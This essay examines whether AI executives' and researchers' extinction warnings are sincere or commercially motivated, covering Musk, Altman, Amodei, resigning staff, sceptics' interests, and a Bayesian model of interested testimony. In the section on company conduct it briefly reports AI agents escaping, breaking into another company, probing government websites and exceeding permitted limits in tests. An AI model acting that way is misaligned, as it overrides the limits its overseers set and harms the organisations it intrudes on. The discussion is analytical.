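In October 2014, answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Elon Musk guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). He also asked for national or international oversight, to make sure "we don't do something very foolish". *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) took its headline from another of his remarks that day.

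Alexander says that Musk had no business ventures in AI at the time. Musk ran no AI company, but he had money in two. Silicon UK reported that he had invested that March in Vicarious, which wanted to build a humanlike mind, and he had earlier put money into DeepMind. He said he had bought the stakes to keep an eye on the technology, and Fortune (2017) likewise reported that worry, not profit, had led him to DeepMind. We have only his word for his motive, but it is easier to believe because he then gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI's risks, when the subject had little money or prestige.

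In February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everybody, which is close to the comparison in the statement he signed eight years later. He didn't expect the machine to be evil, but thought it could kill us without malice, as we kill bacteria when we wash our hands.

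Altman, who ran the start-up funder Y Combinator at the time, was soon thinking about building AI himself. In a private email to Musk on 25 May 2015, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would be paid as they would be at a start-up.

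The email is good evidence that Altman's fear was real, because he wasn't writing for the public. It also shows him using that fear as a reason to build AI, within about three months of the blog post. The following month he joked that AI would probably end the world but that "there'll be great companies" in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes the remark and reports his wish for the US government to spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety. He seems to have felt little conflict between fear and commercial ambition from the start.

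**Amodei.** Alexander traces Amodei's concern to a meeting in October 2013, when Amodei was a biophysics researcher at Stanford. The host was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how to keep very capable AI from doing harm. Amodei was certainly discussing the subject years before Anthropic existed, but in MIRI's (2014) transcript he is often the one doubting the danger. He was sceptical that an AI built from statistical parts whose workings nobody could inspect "would necessarily be dangerous".

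Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, gave the example of an AI that is told to maximise smiling faces and fills the universe with them instead of making anyone happy. According to MIRI's summary, Amodei and another guest found that kind of failure implausible. Amodei also thought it was relatively easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

By July 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with about 55 staff. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said he saw no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful and badly made AI couldn't destroy humanity. He called this a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome at the bad end of the range, and disagreed with those who thought it was the default. He thought there was maybe a better than even chance that the way to make AI safe would become clear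 as powerful AI got closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm and said he wasn't trying to slow AI down.

Amodei now gives a 10 to 25 percent chance of disaster and asks the industry to slow down, so he is therefore more worried than he was in 2017. That same month, jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, summarised Amodei's view that the risk would be much higher if human-level AI came quickly, perhaps because it needed only larger versions of existing methods. Since then, larger versions of broadly similar methods have produced most of the progress, so his change of mind fits the reasoning he gave when he owned no AI company. A critic could still point out that his alarm grew along with his stake, and someone whose fortune depends on those methods may be inclined to overrate them.

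The fear came before the companies, so nobody can fairly say that these men invented it to sell a product. The early record is much weaker evidence of how they use that fear now. Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023 and for light-touch regulation in 2025. He could have sincerely held the same belief both times and still chosen when to mention his fear, and to whom.

The three leaders also did not form their views independently. In August 2014 Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" while discussing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Altman's post recommended the same book as the best thing he had seen on the topic. In 2017 Amodei described the extreme case as the "Nick Bostrom" style of fear, and some of the people he met in 2013 had already been reading a draft of the book. Because one set of arguments largely persuaded all three, their agreement counts for less than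 if they had reached the same view separately.

### People who gave something up

Warnings are better evidence of sincerity when the people giving them risk losing money by speaking. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back the shares of people in his position, but he didn't know that when he refused, so his refusal is still evidence that he was sincere.

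Mills first reported that Jacob Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares. None had vested, or become his to keep, because employees had to stay six months first and Coxon resigned after four. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by raising the company's value. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Two more months of work would have secured at least some of that money, so leaving when he did is fairly strong evidence that he meant what he wrote.

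He did still hold shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. If warnings make AI look valuable, those shares gain. But he accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and wanted the industry to slow down, and neither is an obvious way to help its share price.

Coxon's testimony was also limited. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a rival, but he feared what would happen as the pressure grew. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes him as saying that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He resigned to protest where the industry was going and did not reveal any particular wrongdoing.

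Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the public warnings understate what insiders believe, whereas warnings meant as advertising would presumably overstate it.

Evan Hubinger backed him up the next day. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that people at the company "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans, and he personally put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, highlighted his further admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for solving alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger believed the company was trying its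 best but said it was not clearly on track.

Hubinger is a current employee, so he has an interest that Coxon had mostly given up. He presumably gains if Anthropic prospers, and his field gains if people think alignment is urgent. But part of his post went against his interest, and courts tend to give extra weight to statements that hurt the person making them. A company that markets itself as careful doesn't benefit much when its head of alignment research says it has no plan, weeks before it offers shares to the public.

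Other staff have left more quietly. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi quotes Robert O'Callahan, who enjoyed his job at Google but resigned because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. The post also argues that companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction, mainly through workplace culture but sometimes by refusing permission. Such discouragement, like the restrictive agreements alleged at OpenAI, is hard to reconcile with a wish to publicise the danger, though a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to control what its staff say.

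### Why sincere people can still mislead

Several critics accept all this and are unmoved. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* is among the most hostile commentary on the subject, yet it calls most of the people who fear AI "genuinely sincere". It accuses Anthropic of offering a "commercially useful version" of a real belief. An employer doesn't need its staff to lie if it can hire people who already believe something that helps the business, and it will probably do better with staff who believe it.

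People who believe AI is dangerous also choose employers with that in mind. Amodei told Wiblin that he had joined OpenAI partly because it seemed a good place to think about safety. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. Such choices can make a company's workforce look much more alarmed than the profession as a whole.

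Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new graduates think AI might kill everyone. Half of those 100 take jobs at an AI company to help prevent it, while only a tenth of the other 900 take jobs there. The company then employs 50 worried people and 90 unworried ones. About 36 percent of its staff are worried, compared with 10 percent of the graduates, even though nobody has learned anything frightening at work. But people who find the danger unbearable leave or never apply, which lowers the worried share, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

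Safety research has its own funders and careers, and these have grown enormously. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) found that MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two of the field's main groups, each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Musk's single gift was five times their combined budgets. By 2026, by Marcus's rough guess, people who fear extinction had raised perhaps close to a billion dollars. Someone who joined the field in 2013 can hardly have done it for the money, but someone who joins today may find a good salary, a community and an audience, all of which would be awkward to give up after a change of mind.

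Marcus draws a harsher conclusion from the same history. He doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and he defended Coxon against false claims about his background. But he thinks a decade of such talk has mainly made the leading AI companies richer, because investors "toss in billions more" whenever someone screams that AI will kill us all. He offers no data for this, and the fall in Anthropic's price relative to its sales during 2026 is some evidence against it. He also complains that the safety research these donors paid for has not solved the central problem. That is harder to answer, since Hubinger says much the same.

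Marcus sees little reason to think that people at AI companies understand the world beyond their technical specialty. Ball complained that journalists took Coxon and Hubinger at their word because they build the technology, and quoted Emily Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

The objection is right about some parts of the argument but not others. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. He saw up close how fast models were improving and how hard they were becoming to monitor. Hubinger knows as much as anyone about whether researchers can give a system the goals they intend. Those are the early steps in the chain that leads to loss of control. Neither man has special knowledge of the last step, where the system defeats everyone and people die. Judging that step requires expertise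 in epidemics, armies, power grids and how societies behave in a crisis. People with that expertise have so far found, as the RAND study did, that extinction would be hard to bring about.

But few specialists in biology or war know how capable AI will be in five years. An estimate like Hubinger's requires both kinds of expertise, so his 10 percent combines an informed judgement about AI with a much less informed one about everything else.

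### The sceptics' own interests

If profiting from AI is a reason to discount someone's warning, it is also a reason to question the sceptics. Yann LeCun, who is not worried, now runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. LeCun also says that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and his company is pursuing a different method. Andrew Ng founded DeepLearning.AI and co-founded Coursera, according to NDTV Profit, and both companies sell courses to people who want to learn to use AI. Jensen Huang, who called the warnings made up, runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI runs on. A slowdown would probably hurt Nvidia more than any other company.

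Mark Zuckerberg's position is similar. In September 2026, after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg implied that this was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had on its own delayed a model over safety and security worries, as ETV Bharat reported. He may well be right that companies can manage such decisions alone. He is also spending vast sums on data centres that would be worth less if governments limited what he could train in them.

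None of this shows that the sceptics are wrong. The fact that Ng has sold courses doesn't make his comparison with aeroplanes any better or worse. Other sceptics have no obvious commercial stake, including Bender and Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI. Hall told the BBC that some of the companies' alarm could be marketing before their stock-market listings.

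Self-interest therefore doesn't distinguish the two sides, because both include rich people with something to sell and academics with little to sell. Breakthrough Journal complains that when AI developers express extreme concern, people take it as proof either that the danger is serious or that the developers have a hidden motive. The developers' concern alone doesn't prove either claim.

### What the companies did

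Conduct is harder to fake than an opinion, and in 2026 it pointed in both directions.

After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped some security tests and paused the riskier parts of its own training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to the agent that got out on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did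 not reliably keep to what it was allowed to do.

These pauses cost money in a close race, and companies that saw the danger purely as a slogan would have been less likely to make them. But a company could pause without believing in extinction. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, so lawyers would probably have advised a pause even if everyone there thought extinction absurd. There was also a commercial reason to pause, since business customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions. The pauses show only that the companies took loss of control seriously as a present problem.

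However, both companies kept racing. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after saying it was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of danger in its own policy on cyberattacks. It did restrict the most dangerous abilities to a small group. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay asking the industry to slow down.

Anthropic had also weakened its best-known promise, which was to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The old promise was valuable because it applied even when pausing would hurt the company, and the new policy mostly removes that commitment.

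In his resignation posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, Coxon explained why people might keep building AI even if they really expected a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks. Those at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the risks well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Altman had made roughly the same argument about Google in his 2015 email.

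The argument is coherent, because if one company stops and five others continue, the world may be just as dangerous and have one fewer careful developer. Alexander opposes calls for companies and employees to stop regardless of what others do. He supports working for a global pause, but thinks that driving worried people out of the industry would make things worse if no pause came. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi disagrees, arguing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue, and that resignations have plainly succeeded in raising the alarm.

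Continued racing doesn't prove that the companies' fear is fake, but it should make us suspicious of their reasoning, because the argument for racing supports what each company would want to do for profit anyway. Each company can also use the same argument by pointing to the others. Coxon said that people in the industry were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and used that fear to justify going faster.

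A better test would be how a company responded if a government offered a binding, well-enforced limit on all developers. A company that races only because others do should accept the limit, even if it would lose its lead. One that kept objecting to each specific proposal would seem more likely to want to race. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 counts against it only somewhat, because a California law could not have bound developers everywhere.

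### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim false because of where it came from or who gains by it. A standard example involves the chemist August Kekulé, who said he thought of benzene's ring shape while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is a bad reason to believe anything about chemistry, but chemists know from experiments unrelated to the dream that benzene does have a ring.

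What a speaker stands to gain or lose doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. "AI companies profit from the fear of extinction, so AI won't cause extinction" makes the mistake of assuming it does, and so does "Huang sells chips, so the danger must be real". The companies' defenders should avoid the flattering version, which treats a personal sacrifice as proof that a warning is true. Coxon's lost shares show that he believed what he said, but they aren't direct evidence about whether a machine could kill everyone, since people have given up far more than shares for beliefs that turned out to be false.

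The source of a claim matters when we rely on the speaker's word. If Bengio publishes an argument, readers can examine each step, so his financial interests are irrelevant. But when Hubinger says that the chance is over 10 percent, outsiders cannot reconstruct how he reached that number. Anyone who moves towards his figure is trusting his judgement, so it is fair to ask what might have biased it. Much of the public debate depends on this kind of trust, since most people will never check the arguments themselves.

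### How much a speaker's interest should count

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a person's self-interest matters when they give a warning. The warning's strength as evidence depends on how much more likely they are to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't.

Suppose that before hearing anyone you put the chance of a serious danger at 5 percent. A disinterested expert would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real, and with probability 0.3 if it weren't, because experts make mistakes. Imagine 1,000 worlds like that. The danger is real in 50 of them, and the expert warns in 45. It is unreal in the other 950, and the expert warns in 285 of those. A warning therefore comes in 330 worlds, and in 45 of them it is true, so your belief should rise from 5 percent to about 14:

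P(danger | warning) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.136

Now suppose the warning comes from a company that benefits from warning and would do so with probability 0.8 even if there were no danger. It gives false warnings in 760 worlds instead of 285. Of its 805 warnings, 45 are true, so your belief rises only to about 5.6 percent. All these numbers are invented. The table adds two more speakers for comparison.

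| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Belief after the warning, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 0.9 | 0.3 | 14% |
| Company that gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.6% |
| Company that always warns equally often | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Company that tends to hide real dangers | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.2% |

Self-interest can make a warning almost worthless as evidence, but in the first three cases the warning never makes the danger less believable than it was before. For a warning to count against the danger, as in the last row, a company would have to be more likely to warn of imaginary dangers than of real ones. This is possible, since tobacco and oil companies kept quiet about real dangers. But it is a strange theory of the AI companies, because many employees who know the truth would have to stay silent, and those who have left say the public statements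 were too mild.

The result depends mostly on the 0.8 probability that commercial interest alone would lead an AI company to issue warnings. As a rough check, Meta and Nvidia also gain if people think AI is powerful, yet their leaders dismiss the warnings, so 0.8 looks too high for a typical AI company. It may be closer to the truth for Anthropic, which attracts staff and customers partly by taking the danger seriously.

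The same calculation works for denials. If Huang would have a 90 percent chance of dismissing the danger if it were unreal and an 80 percent chance if it were real, his dismissal should lower a 5 percent estimate that the danger is real to only about 4.5 percent.

Several witnesses can raise belief more than one can. If a disinterested expert warns after the company has, belief goes from 5.6 percent to about 15 percent. This assumes that the expert reached the conclusion independently, but many people in this debate read the same book in 2014 or discussed the question with each other. A tenth witness from that circle therefore adds much less evidence than the first. Someone who worked on epidemics or war and had never met any of them would add more.

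The reader's starting estimate also matters. A reader who started at one in a million should move only to about three in a million after a disinterested expert's warning. No number of sincere warnings from the same circle, even from people with no money at stake, will bring that reader anywhere near Hubinger's figure. The reader and Hubinger would do better to argue about the steps in the chain than about anyone's shares.

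Insiders are most useful on things only they can see. Coxon knows what his colleagues said in private, and Hubinger knows whether Anthropic has a plan for controlling a superintelligence. Hubinger says it doesn't, although the opposite answer would better serve his employer's interests.
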